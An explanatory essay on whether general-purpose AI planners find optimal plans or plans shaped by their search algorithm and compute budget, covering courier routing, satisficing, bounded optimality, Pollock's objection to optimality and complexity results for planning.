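# Whether general-purpose planners find optimal solutions or solutions shaped by their search and compute

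## Planning, search and the question

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before taking them. A planner is a program that takes a goal and a description of the world and returns a plan, a course of action that should reach the goal. The field is about as old as AI itself. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the first planner, the General Problem Solver, in the late 1950s. In *Computational Models of Planning*, Geffner (2013) contrasts planning with two other ways of getting a machine to act well. A programmer can write the responses by hand, such as backing up when too close to a wall, or the machine can learn them by trial and error. A planner instead works out its response from a model of the situation, so it can handle a task that nobody foresaw.

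Working out what to do takes computation, and every machine has a limited amount. The question is whether a planner that handles many kinds of problems returns the best plan or one shaped by how it searched and how much time it had.

### A courier's round

A courier has to deliver parcels by van from a depot to a list of addresses. Her planning problem consists of a starting state (van at the depot, parcels on board), a goal (every parcel delivered, van back at the depot) and a set of actions (drive from one address to another, hand over a parcel), each with its effects and a cost, measured here in minutes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. When events are unpredictable, a plan may instead have to be a rule for choosing actions, such as "if nobody answers, try the neighbour".

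Geffner gives the standard formal definition. A planning problem has a set of states, a known initial state s₀, a set of goal states, a function f(a, s) that gives the state resulting from action a in state s, and a cost c(a, s) for taking a in s. A sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ is a plan if each action is possible in the state where it is taken and the last one produces a goal state. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

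The function f and the costs c make up the model. For the courier, the model is a road map with driving times. The planner computes only with this map, and the actual streets affect the outcome only when somebody drives the route.

A goal divides outcomes into those that reach it and those that don't. A utility function makes finer distinctions by giving every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The courier's firm might score a round by adding ten to the minutes driven for each late parcel, then negating the total.

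The search algorithm decides which candidate plans the planner examines, in what order, and when to stop. The compute budget is the time, memory or number of steps the planner may use before it must answer. Most planners save compute by using quick estimates. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal. Geffner gives the example of searching for the best road from Los Angeles to New York. Without a heuristic, a standard shortest-path algorithm first works out the best routes to every city closer to Los Angeles than New York is, including Mexico City. With the straight-line distance to New York as a heuristic, it searches toward the north-east. An evaluation function estimates how good a position or plan is when computing the true utility would take too long. A dispatcher uses one when scoring routes by total distance because simulating the day's traffic for each route is too slow.

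### Why planners search

With five stops, the courier can go to any of five addresses first, any of the remaining four second, and so on, which makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. The product grows very quickly. Geffner considers ten million states a second a realistic speed for a computer generating the states of a planning problem. Suppose, generously, that a computer could check whole routes at that speed:

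| Stops | Possible orders | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 12 millionths of a second |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | about a third of a second |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 7,700 years |

If every road takes equally long in both directions, the count includes each round trip twice, once in each direction. Removing the duplicates would cut the search from 7,700 years to 3,850, which is still too long to be useful to the courier.

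Real logistics problems are harder, because the order of stops is only one of the choices. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) describes a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. The action "load this container on this truck at this place" has 45 million possible versions, and that doesn't include any driving actions.

So no planner can go through all the plans. It is tempting to conclude that the best plan is out of reach, but that does not follow. Much of the work in the 20-stop case is repetition. Once the van has served a certain set of addresses and stands at a certain one, the order in which it got there no longer matters, and the planner need only keep the quickest way of reaching that situation. There are about 10.5 million such situations for 20 stops, which a computer can work through in seconds. (The trick has its limits. With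 60 stops there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ situations, more than there were orders for 20.)

Cleverer methods can solve much larger problems exactly. William Cook, Keld Helsgaun and two colleagues describe an extreme case in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they computed a tour that takes a little over 178 days to walk and proved that no reordering of the stops would save even one second.

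One program builds a very good tour, and another calculates a lower bound on the length of any tour. The second program starts with an easier problem, in which the traveller can split in half at a fork and take both branches, and then adds restrictions step by step. Every real tour is still allowed in the easier problem, so its best answer can never be longer than the shortest real tour. When the lower bound equals the length of the tour already found, that tour is optimal, and there is no need to check the others. Smaller cases can be solved very quickly. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a tour of 383 mountain peaks took 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer.

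The number of possible plans therefore rules out checking them one by one. Whether it also rules out other methods depends on the structure of the problem. Researchers have spent decades on specialised work on route-finding, which most problems have not received.

### What makes a planner general-purpose

The Korean tour came from software built for one kind of problem. A general-purpose planner, by contrast, accepts many kinds of problems and goals, all described in a common format. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating planners built on language models, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) describe the field's product as software for "a never-before-seen planning problem".

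Planning problems are usually described in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from the first International Planning Competition in 1998. One part of a PDDL description lists the kinds of action available, with their conditions and effects. For example, driving from A to B requires the van to be at A, and afterwards the van is at B and no longer at A. The other part lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Aiello and Georgievski use the same scheme for a person locked in a house without keys, where the plan is to get the keys, open the door and leave. A planner that can read the courier's problem can also read this one without changes to its code.

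A program for a single puzzle can have a solution method built in. In Blocks World, a standard test problem, the task is to rearrange towers of blocks into other towers. Katz and colleagues point out that a two-step recipe solves every instance: put all the blocks on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. The recipe needs no search, but it doesn't work for other problems, such as delivering parcels. Its plans can also be longer than necessary, because it takes apart towers that were already right. A general planner receives only the facts and the actions, so it has to derive for itself any knowledge of how best to solve such problems.

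The competition tests this sort of generality. Entrants submit their planners, and the organisers then run them on new problems. Every planner gets the same hardware and the same time and memory limits, so the results reflect what each can do within a fixed compute budget.

Planners are general only to a degree. Geffner expects a general planner to solve many problems from many domains, including unfamiliar ones, as long as the domains are not too hard. He does not expect it to solve every problem from every domain efficiently. A planner is also not always the right tool for a problem that fits the planning format. Sudoku fits, but Katz and colleagues would use a different kind of solver for it. A language model accepts an even wider range of requests, since anyone can give it a goal in ordinary English. Katz and colleagues place the vaguer of these tasks outside standard planning until someone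 has specified the states, actions and goals, because without them there is no firm way to check whether an answer is correct.

### Three ways to get a poor plan

Suppose the courier follows her planner's route and half the parcels arrive late. There are three quite different explanations.

The goal may have been wrong. The dispatcher asked for the fewest kilometres, but the customers wanted their parcels before noon. The planner may still have found the best route for the goal it was given.

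The planner's model may be wrong, as when its map shows a bridge that the city closed last week. Even the Korean tour is optimal only for the walking times in the routing software that Cook's group used, and the proof doesn't account for obstacles missing from that data, such as a locked gate. *Planning Bias* (Paredes, Frank and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that omits right turns. No search algorithm can then produce a plan that contains one, so an observer can't learn anything about how the planner searches from the missing right turns.

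Another possibility is that the search was limited, so the planner did not return the better route even though its goal and map were right. It may have run out of time, or its algorithm may have discarded the better route early and would never have gone back to it, however long it ran. A misleading evaluation function is also a search limit, since the planner relies on a rough score only because the exact one would take too much computation.

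The remedies differ too. More computing time can help only when the problem is a limited search. It won't help if the route depends on a closed bridge, and it may make the plan worse if the goal is wrong. For example, a planner that minimises distance may use an extra hour to cut another two kilometres by leaving the most urgent parcel until last.

### The two claims

With the goal and the model held fixed, what remains is the effect of the search. Two claims about it compete:

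1. A capable planner's answer follows from its goal. The planner will find the best plan, so anyone who knows the goal and the situation can predict the answer without knowing how the planner works.
2. A planner's answer is a joint product of its utility function and its algorithmic biases. To predict the answer, one has to know something about the search as well.

"Algorithmic bias" means any systematic effect of the search algorithm on which plan the planner returns when the goal and model stay the same. The term does not refer to unfairness here.

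Herbert Simon, the co-author of that first planner, drew much the same contrast in the 1970s, writing about people and firms as much as machines. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, he calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the goal under the given conditions. His example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. If the prices and requirements are fixed, there is one right answer, no matter who computes it or how. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so whether it is rational depends on the process behind it. He thought economists had mostly studied substantive rationality and psychologists procedural rationality.

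In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), Simon also says that the first kind of explanation often works very well. An economist can predict how a firm will change its prices after a new sales tax by assuming only that the firm maximises profit, without knowing how anyone there makes decisions. But when a system is pushed hard enough, its inner limits "show through". A bridge is a flat surface to drive on until a load is too heavy for it. A motor reverses when required, but if it has to reverse faster than it can, its behaviour reveals how it is built.

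The claim that planners find optimal solutions is correct for a five-stop round, where any competent planner will find the best of the 120 orders, however it works. The disagreement seems to be about hard problems, and whether a sufficiently capable planner makes them easy. The boundary between hard and easy problems does change. Simon's example of an optimum beyond computation was the travelling-salesman problem, the usual name for the courier's problem, and he expected it to defeat future computers as well as those of his day. He was too pessimistic about it. Whether he was also wrong about planning in general is important to arguments about a "planning oracle", a hypothetical AI that only answers requests with plans.

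In principle, we can test this by keeping the goal and the model fixed, changing the search algorithm or the compute budget, and seeing whether the plan changes. Ties complicate the test slightly. If roads take equally long both ways, the courier's best loop is just as good in reverse, so something in the algorithm, rather than the goal, must determine which direction she drives. The first claim can therefore be only that the planner finds one of the best plans. The tied plans may differ in ways the utility function ignores, such as whether the van passes a school at half past eight.

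Near-ties are more troublesome, because a route one per cent longer than the best can visit the stops in a very different order. A planner that always comes within one per cent of the best route supports the first claim for a dispatcher who wants to know when the van will be back. But someone who needs to know which street the van will be in at ten o'clock may not be able to predict that without examining the planner's search algorithm.

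## What "optimal" can mean for an agent with limited time

Suppose the dispatcher's computer finds a decent route in one second and, after two hours, finds the shortest route, which saves ten minutes of driving. By the definition used so far, the two-hour route is optimal because no other route is shorter. But a courier who waits for it gets home nearly two hours later than one who leaves with the decent route. "Optimal" could describe the route, the decision about when to stop computing, or the program that produces both, and the claim that planners find optimal solutions means something different in each case.

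### Four standards of rationality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards for an agent, which is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them.

A *perfectly rational* agent acts at every moment to maximise its expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A perfectly rational courier would leave at eight o'clock on the best route without spending any time working it out. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time.

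A *calculatively rational* agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started deliberating. At ten o'clock, the courier gets the route that would have been best at eight. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that chooses the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. They consider calculative rationality the standard that AI research had mostly studied.

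For each decision, an agent with *metalevel rationality* picks the best combination of a series of computations and the action they lead to. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality in 1971, as opposed to the perfect "type I", and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

That standard is almost as demanding as perfect rationality, though it sounds sensible for the courier. In a chess game with a time limit per move, a type II player runs the computation that leads to the best move, out of all those that finish in time. Usually some short computation leads to the best possible move, such as one that happens to examine that move first and then stops. But the player would already have to know the best move to pick that computation. Choosing a computation also takes time, so the player may face a regress of choosing how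 to choose.

*Bounded optimality* applies to programs instead of single decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better across the situations it will meet, though some of its individual decisions may be poor. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, prefers this standard because some program can always meet it. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, must do better than all the others.

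### The best program for a given machine

In slightly simplified notation, Russell and Subramanian's definition is:

best program = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L(M)

M is the machine, with its particular speed and memory. L(M) is the set of all programs that M can run, and l is any one of them. E is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability. Running l on M in an environment produces a whole history of events, and each history has a utility. V(l, M, E), the value of running l on M, is the average of these utilities across E, weighted by the probability of each environment. "Argmax" means the l that makes V largest.

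The formula needs no separate penalty for computation time. The world keeps changing while the program computes, so the history already includes the effects of any delay.

The formula for perfect rationality is the same, except that the maximisation covers every possible rule for turning perceptions into actions, including rules that no program on M could carry out in time. A chess program that searches every line of play to its end would choose the best move in each position, but under tournament rules it would run out of time and lose every game.

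For a machine with 8 megabytes of memory, L(M) contains 2 to the power 2²⁶ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play chess at all, but at least one must have the best expected score. Russell and Subramanian don't identify such a program, and finding one may be harder than any of the planning problems it would solve.

### Sorting mail

For a much simpler machine, an automated mail sorter, they did find the best program and prove it was the best. The sorter reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to deal with each letter before the next arrives, and the gap between letters varies.

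The machine has several reading rules, each with a known running time and a known chance of reading the postcode correctly, called its quality. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the answer from the best rule that has finished.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the calculation with three rules. The quick one takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slow rule alone finishes in time in 30 per cent of cases, so its value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The same arithmetic gives the values of the other programs:

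| Program | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

The most accurate rule is a poor choice here because it so often fails to finish. "Medium only" and "quick, then medium" tie for best on average, but their results on individual letters differ. If the deadline falls after three seconds, "quick, then medium" has produced a weak guess, while "medium only" has produced nothing.

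When the deadline is known, the best program is always a single rule, the most accurate one that can finish in time. A sequence of rules can do better if the deadline is uncertain. In a simulated letter sorter with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware, at the most productive setting (about six letters a minute). Its advantage grew as the time between letters became more variable.

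The proof covers only programs that run a fixed list of ready-made rules, so it doesn't rule out that a cleverer kind of program could sort more mail on the same chip.

### Optimal up to a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is hard to prove for anything much richer than the mail sorter, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser version, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. It applies to families of environments that can grow without limit in complexity, such as delivery rounds with more and more stops. A program l has the property if there are two fixed numbers, k and n₀, such that for every complexity n above n₀ and every rival program l′:

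V\*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, E)

Here kM is the same machine made k times faster (or given k times the memory), and V\* is the value in the worst environment of complexity n. The program's worst-case value on a machine k times faster is therefore at least as high as any other program's on the original machine.

A program can therefore pass the test even if it does badly on small problems and is slower than necessary by a constant factor. It fails if the slowdown factor keeps growing as problems get larger. The courier's round from the previous section can be planned by checking every order of stops or by keeping only the quickest way into each situation. At 10 stops there are about 700 times as many orders as situations, and a machine 700 times faster would roughly make up the difference. At 20 stops the ratio is about 230 billion. No single k is large enough for every size, so the order-checking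 program fails the test.

With this slack, one program can cope with any deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. With the three reading rules, it runs nothing first, then quick, then quick again, then slow. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. "Quick, then medium" on the original machine reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7, so it never has the better answer.

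The looser property is useful for designing software, but it is little help in predicting what a particular planner will return on a particular machine, because k can be very large.

### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed giving up the search for the best option. His decision-maker takes the first option that reaches an aspiration level, the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results. By 1956 he was calling this "satisficing". His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and has to answer each offer before he sees the next. The aspiration level tends to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they aren't.

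The reduction in search can be enormous. Simon estimated that 16 chess moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tried.

In a paper written around 1988 that went online much later, Othar Hansson and Andrew Mayer argued that satisficing, or accepting a good-enough solution, is a form of optimising that takes the search itself into account (Hansson and Mayer (2013), *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*). They imagine a general with two colonels. One can produce a brilliant and safe battle plan in three days, and the other a somewhat risky one in under three hours. If the general had both plans on his desk, he would almost certainly take the brilliant one. But he has to choose between the colonels before either plan exists,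 so he must also weigh how long each will take. If time is short enough, the riskier plan is the optimal choice.

An appendix to Simon's paper supports this reading, at least for the house. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days and must sell by the third, and each offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000. On the last day he has to take whatever he is offered, which is $15,000 on average. On the second day he should therefore accept anything above $15,000, so he can expect $16,000 on average if he waits until then. That means he should hold out for more than $16,000 on the first day. The falling aspiration level follows from maximising the expected price.

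The calculation works because the seller knows the odds of every future offer. Simon's main argument is that people usually don't know such things, including how much time and effort further search would take and how to weigh that against a better result.

Hansson and Mayer found a limit to their own approach. Suppose an algorithm guarantees the best combination of a short path and little computation. It must examine every state on the path it returns. It can't examine any others, because a run that skipped them would have found the same path with less computation. But without examining other states, it can't rule out a shorter path elsewhere. An agent therefore can't guarantee this kind of optimum unless it knows the optimum in advance, so the best it can do is choose well on average.

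They showed that this is sometimes feasible. Their system decided how many moves ahead a program should look when solving the Eight Puzzle, a small sliding-tile puzzle. The user in this case rated a 20-move solution after eight minutes about as highly as a 93-move solution after four. The system made the best available choice 88.3 per cent of the time. But the problem was tiny, and the experimenters had supplied the user's preferences themselves.

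Satisficing seems to be a form of optimising when the costs and odds are known, and a separate rule when they aren't. This distinction hardly matters for predicting a planner's answer. If the seller's offers are $12,000, $16,000 and $18,000, in that order, he sells for $16,000 on the second day. If the last two change places, he sells for $18,000. His thresholds are perfectly calculated in both cases, but the price he gets still depends on the order of the offers. A planner's answer likewise depends on the order in which its search algorithm finds the options.

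### Pollock's objection

All of this assumes that a best plan exists, even if nobody can afford to find it. The philosopher John Pollock denied that. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, argues that for an agent acting in the open world "the best plan" usually has no meaning, however much computation is available. His argument has four premises:

1. **Agents must choose whole plans, because actions interact.** A truck can carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver together, at some risk to its springs, or separately. Carrying both at once may be the best single action, and two trips may still be better.
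2. **Agents have to make local plans.** These are small plans for particular goals. What an agent knows and wants keeps changing, and it can't redo its planning for everything each time.
3. **Local plans can be extended.** It is nearly always possible to add steps that serve some other, unrelated goal.
4. **On the usual view, a plan is worth adopting only if no competing plan has a higher expected value.** Two plans compete if carrying out both is worse than carrying out just one of them.

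Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering to office 1 is worth 10, delivering to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the battery is worth 5. Only one delivery is needed, so the plan "deliver to office 1" competes with "deliver to office 2, then recharge", which is worth 13. The office 1 plan therefore isn't optimal. The new plan isn't either, since "deliver to office 1, then recharge" is worth 15. Adding another errand to the office 2 plan makes it the better one again, and so on. Pollock concludes that there are normally no optimal local plans, and that the usual view would therefore forbid the robot to adopt any plan.

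Pollock uses the truck example to argue that delivering a document and recharging a battery should be compared as a pair with a single delivery, even though they are two plans. The truck's two trips are also a combination of two unrelated plans, and ignoring such combinations would lead to the wrong choice there.

The third premise is easier to dispute, because the argument needs an endless supply of worthwhile errands. If the robot's working life ends, the series can stop at a plan that covers all of it. Pollock discusses such "universal plans", which specify what an agent will do for the rest of its existence. They can't be extended, and he accepts that comparing them by expected value is at least plausible. Russell and Subramanian's definition avoids the problem similarly. Their utility function scores whole histories, and they compare programs, each of which determines what the agent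 does in every situation. A machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best.

The drawback of this reply, which Pollock stresses, is the size of a universal plan. An agent that notices only 300 yes-or-no features of the world can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ situations, about 10⁹⁰, and a universal plan needs an instruction for each. One of his own examples shows why this problem is less serious than it looks. Three hundred blocks lie on a table, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. A press costs $2 and a removed block earns $100. Half the blocks are probably greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. There are 300 chances to press, and for $1 a player can look at the table between presses. The possible states of knowledge number more than 10⁷⁴⁴, and none of the planners that Pollock surveyed could solve the problem. The people he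 asked quickly saw that the best plan was to press every button once and never look, because they didn't have to consider the states that this plan would never reach.

A more serious problem is the information required. Somebody has to supply a utility for every complete history and a probability for every environment, and hardly any user of a planner could do that. A single plan also no longer has its own score. The courier's route is optimal only as part of the best overall policy, or within limits somebody has set, such as one van, one set of parcels and one day. Pollock's objection is to optimality for open-ended agents, such as a rover exploring an unknown planet. He accepts it within set limits and thinks a mail-delivery robot might well be built that way, and his argument doesn't affect the proof about the 81,998 Korean bars.

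For such agents, he instead proposes merging all the agent's adopted plans into a master plan and changing it whenever the change would raise the plan's expected value. Unlike a satisficer, the agent replaces a good plan when it finds a better one. It never finishes looking for improvements, so the plan it is following at any moment depends on which changes it has considered and in what order.

### Efficient relative to humans

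Some arguments about advanced AI require only that a planner be *efficient relative to humans*, which is a much weaker condition than optimality. It means that no human can predictably find a move that is better, by the planner's own utility function, than the one the planner chose.

The word "predictably" matters because a person who disagrees with a strong chess program will sometimes be right by luck. The program is still efficient relative to her if she can't tell beforehand when she will be right.

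An optimal planner is efficient relative to everyone who has the same information, but a planner can be efficient relative to some agents without being optimal. For example, a chess program can be far better than any human and still lose to next year's program. Bounded optimality is different from relative efficiency. The best possible chess program for a pocket calculator may lose to a good club player, while a wasteful program on a huge computer may beat everyone. Relative efficiency also concerns only how good a move is, so someone may be confident that she can't improve on the program's next move and have no idea what it will be.

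### A slow win at chess

Suppose a chess program can force checkmate in three moves. It plays a different move, which forces checkmate in nine. Whether this was a mistake depends on the standard and also on the utility function:

| Standard | Only the result counts | A faster win scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Passes: the two moves tie | Fails |
| Calculative rationality | Passes | Fails, if this was its final answer |
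| Metalevel rationality (type II) | Passes | Passes if finding the faster win would have cost more than it gained |
| Bounded optimality | One move can't settle it | One move can't settle it |
| Satisficing | Passes | Passes if a nine-move win is good enough |
| Efficiency relative to humans | Passes | Fails if people can predictably spot the faster win |

If a chess program's utility function counts only wins, draws and losses, a quicker mate is no better than a slower one. A spectator who sees a quicker mate than the program's hasn't outplayed it by that standard, though she may feel that she has.

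Bounded optimality can't be judged in either column because it depends on the program's results over all its games. The best program for a small machine might sometimes fail to win a won game, if the computation needed to prevent this would make it lose more points elsewhere. The asymptotic version doesn't apply to ordinary chess because the board has a fixed size.

Pollock's objection has little force here either. A game has a fixed end and a single result, so adding an errand to a losing plan can't improve it.

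Simon discussed almost exactly this case, writing that a player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without worrying about whether there is another. He added that it would be very hard to predict which mate the player would choose, because no theory predicted the order in which people examine their options. A program's code specifies that order. Knowing that the program scores only the result is enough to predict that it will win from this position, but predicting its move requires knowing how it searches.

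## Whether computational hardness puts the best plan out of reach

As the courier's 20-stop round shows, the number of possible plans is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. A better measure is how fast the work must grow, whatever the method, as the problem gets bigger. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, uses this measure, and its results for planning are mostly discouraging. Some people have concluded from such results that advanced AI will run into much the same limits as humans.

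### What the terms mean

In complexity theory, a method counts as efficient if its running time grows polynomially with the problem's size n, for example like n² or n³. Doubling the size multiplies an n³ running time by eight. An exponential running time such as 2ⁿ doubles with each extra item, so 20 extra items multiply it by about a million.

Researchers compare problems by turning them into yes-or-no questions. "What is the shortest round?" becomes "Is there a round of three hours or less?" Anyone who has such a round can prove that the answer is yes by adding up the driving times. The class NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for everything in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. The courier's problem is NP-hard. Nobody has found an efficient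 method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists think none exists, but nobody has proved it.

The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest of them are *PSPACE-complete*, and researchers generally assume that these are harder than NP-complete problems.

A question is *undecidable* if no program answers it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. A program may handle many cases, but on some it will give a wrong answer or never stop.

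These labels describe whole families of problems, usually by their worst cases. If a problem is NP-hard, and if P ≠ NP as most researchers believe, every exact method is slow on some instances. There may be many such instances or few, and the label doesn't identify them.

### How hard planning is in general

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied problems that describe the world with a finite list of true-or-false conditions, such as "Block A has nothing on top of it." Each action has preconditions and makes some conditions true or false. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists, good or bad, is PSPACE-complete.

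With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible states, or about 10³⁰ for 100 conditions. A plan need never visit a state twice, so the shortest plan always has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, though it may still be astronomically long. A planner can check whether such a plan exists using little memory but an enormous amount of time. It tries each state in turn as the halfway point and checks whether a plan leads there from the start. It then reuses the same memory to check whether a plan leads from there to the goal. It checks each half by splitting it the same way, and n rounds of halving are enough.

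That puts planning inside PSPACE. To show that it is among the hardest problems in that class, Bylander built planning problems that simulate a computer with limited memory. A condition might mean "symbol x is in memory position i", and each action carries out part of a step of the computer's program. The goal is reachable only if the program ends by accepting its input. A planner that solved all such problems quickly could therefore quickly predict the outcome of any such program.

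The result holds even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects, but it depends on actions being able to make conditions false. If actions can only make conditions true, the problem is NP-complete, because each useful action makes at least one more condition true and so the plan needs no more steps than there are conditions. These results apply to planners of any design.

Richer descriptions of the world make planning even harder. David Chapman showed that planning is undecidable in a format whose actions can, in effect, create new objects. *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice* (Helmert, 2006) explains that with such actions there may be infinitely many states, so a planner can't restrict its search to plans below some maximum length.

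Uncertainty can have the same effect in a world with finitely many states. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that planning is undecidable when actions have chance outcomes, the planner can't fully observe the state, and plans can be any length. No program can always tell whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. Even with finitely many states, there are infinitely many possible beliefs about them. A fixed deadline makes the question decidable because only finitely many plans fit before it.

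### Some plan and the best plan

Suppose a shopper needs every tool on a list, and the shop sells tools only in bundles of three. The shopper can easily get all the tools by buying every bundle, but finding the fewest bundles that cover the list is NP-hard. In Bylander's terms, each purchase is a very simple action, with no preconditions and three effects.

Many of the field's test problems show the same split. In Blocks World, unstacking everything first always works but often wastes moves. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) describe a better method that is still fast. It moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can and otherwise puts a block on the table. Its plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest.

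They also proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard and traced the difficulty to situations they call deadlocks. Suppose block A stands on C and block D stands on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Neither A nor D can move straight to its place because the other is in the way. One has to go to the table first, so the swap takes three moves instead of two.

The length of the shortest plan is m − q + r, where m is the number of blocks, q is the number already in place, and r is the smallest number of extra moves needed to break all the deadlocks. In the example this gives 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. With one deadlock, r is obvious. In a large problem the deadlocks overlap, and moving one block to the table may break several of them at once, which makes it hard to choose the smallest set of blocks to move. At a deadlock, Gupta and Nau's fast method moves one of the blocks arbitrarily instead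 of looking for the smallest set, so two versions that choose differently can return different plans for the same problem. If there are no deadlocks, the method finds the shortest plan.

Malte Helmert proved in 2003 that finding the best plan is NP-hard in Logistics, a competition problem about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, even though delivering the packages one at a time always works. *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* covers five more competition problems, including ones about satellites and planetary rovers. In all five, a planner can quickly find some plan by dealing with one subgoal at a time, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

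In these problems, a plan either reaches the goal or doesn't. A planner with a utility function may also have to decide which goals are worth pursuing. *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* examines planners that maximise the utility of the goals they achieve minus the cost of achieving them. On a finer scale of hardness than the one above, this problem is in a harder class than finding the shortest plan.

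### When coming close is hard too

Gupta and Nau's guarantee of a plan at most twice the shortest length is fairly good, but not every planning problem allows such a guarantee. Helmert, Mattmüller and Röger's *Approximation Properties of Planning Benchmarks* classifies the problems from the first four planning competitions by how close to the optimum an efficient method can be guaranteed to come.

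For planning in general, the answer is not close at all. Bäckström, Jonsson and Ordyniak (2021), in *Cost-Optimal Planning, Delete Relaxation, Approximability, and Heuristics*, cite a 1999 result by Jonsson. For a problem with n conditions, it is PSPACE-hard to approximate the length of the shortest plan to within a factor of

2^(n − n^(1−ε))

for any ε between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and ε = ½, the factor is 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. Since no shortest plan for 100 conditions can have more than 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps, a guarantee that loose would be almost worthless, and in general even that much is out of reach for an efficient method.

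If actions never undo anything, a plan without useless steps has at most n steps, so it is at most n times as long as the shortest plan. But Bäckström and colleagues show that guaranteeing a factor much better than n is NP-hard if actions may require some conditions to be false.

This also matters for planners that solve ordinary problems, because many of them compute their heuristic by assuming that actions never undo anything. A heuristic that never overestimates the remaining cost is in effect an approximation method, so if it is quick to compute, it must be far too low on some problems (again assuming the usual view that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly).

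### What an almost perfect heuristic would buy

In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2008) tested whether better heuristics would at least solve the easier problems. They assumed a heuristic far better than planners can usually compute.

A\* is the standard search algorithm for finding optimal plans. For each state it reaches, A\* adds the cost so far, g, to the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost, h, then continues from the state with the lowest sum. If h never overestimates, a sum of 46 means a plan through that state might cost as little as 46. So A\* has to examine every state whose sum is below 47 before it can prove that a 47-step plan is optimal.

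With a perfect heuristic there would be no such states. Helmert and Röger call a heuristic "almost perfect" if it falls short of the true remaining cost by at most a small constant. Research from the 1970s had suggested that A\* would need few steps with such a heuristic, but that work assumed that a search can reach each state in only one way, which isn't true of common planning problems.

One of their examples is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. A person can easily see that the best plan is to carry two balls at a time. With 16 balls, that takes eight loaded trips of five steps each (pick up, pick up, move, put down, put down) and seven one-step trips back, or 47 steps.

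The difficulty for A\* is that the robot can take the balls in any order and any pairing, so about half of the 10 million states lie on some 47-step plan. If the heuristic is too low by one, every one of these states looks as if it might lead to a 46-step plan. A\* has to examine them all:

| Balls | Steps in the best plan | States examined, heuristic 1 too low | States examined, heuristic 3 too low | All states |
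|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 125 | 246 | 256 |
| 8 | 23 | 5,885 | 11,758 | 11,776 |
| 16 | 47 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 | 10,092,544 |

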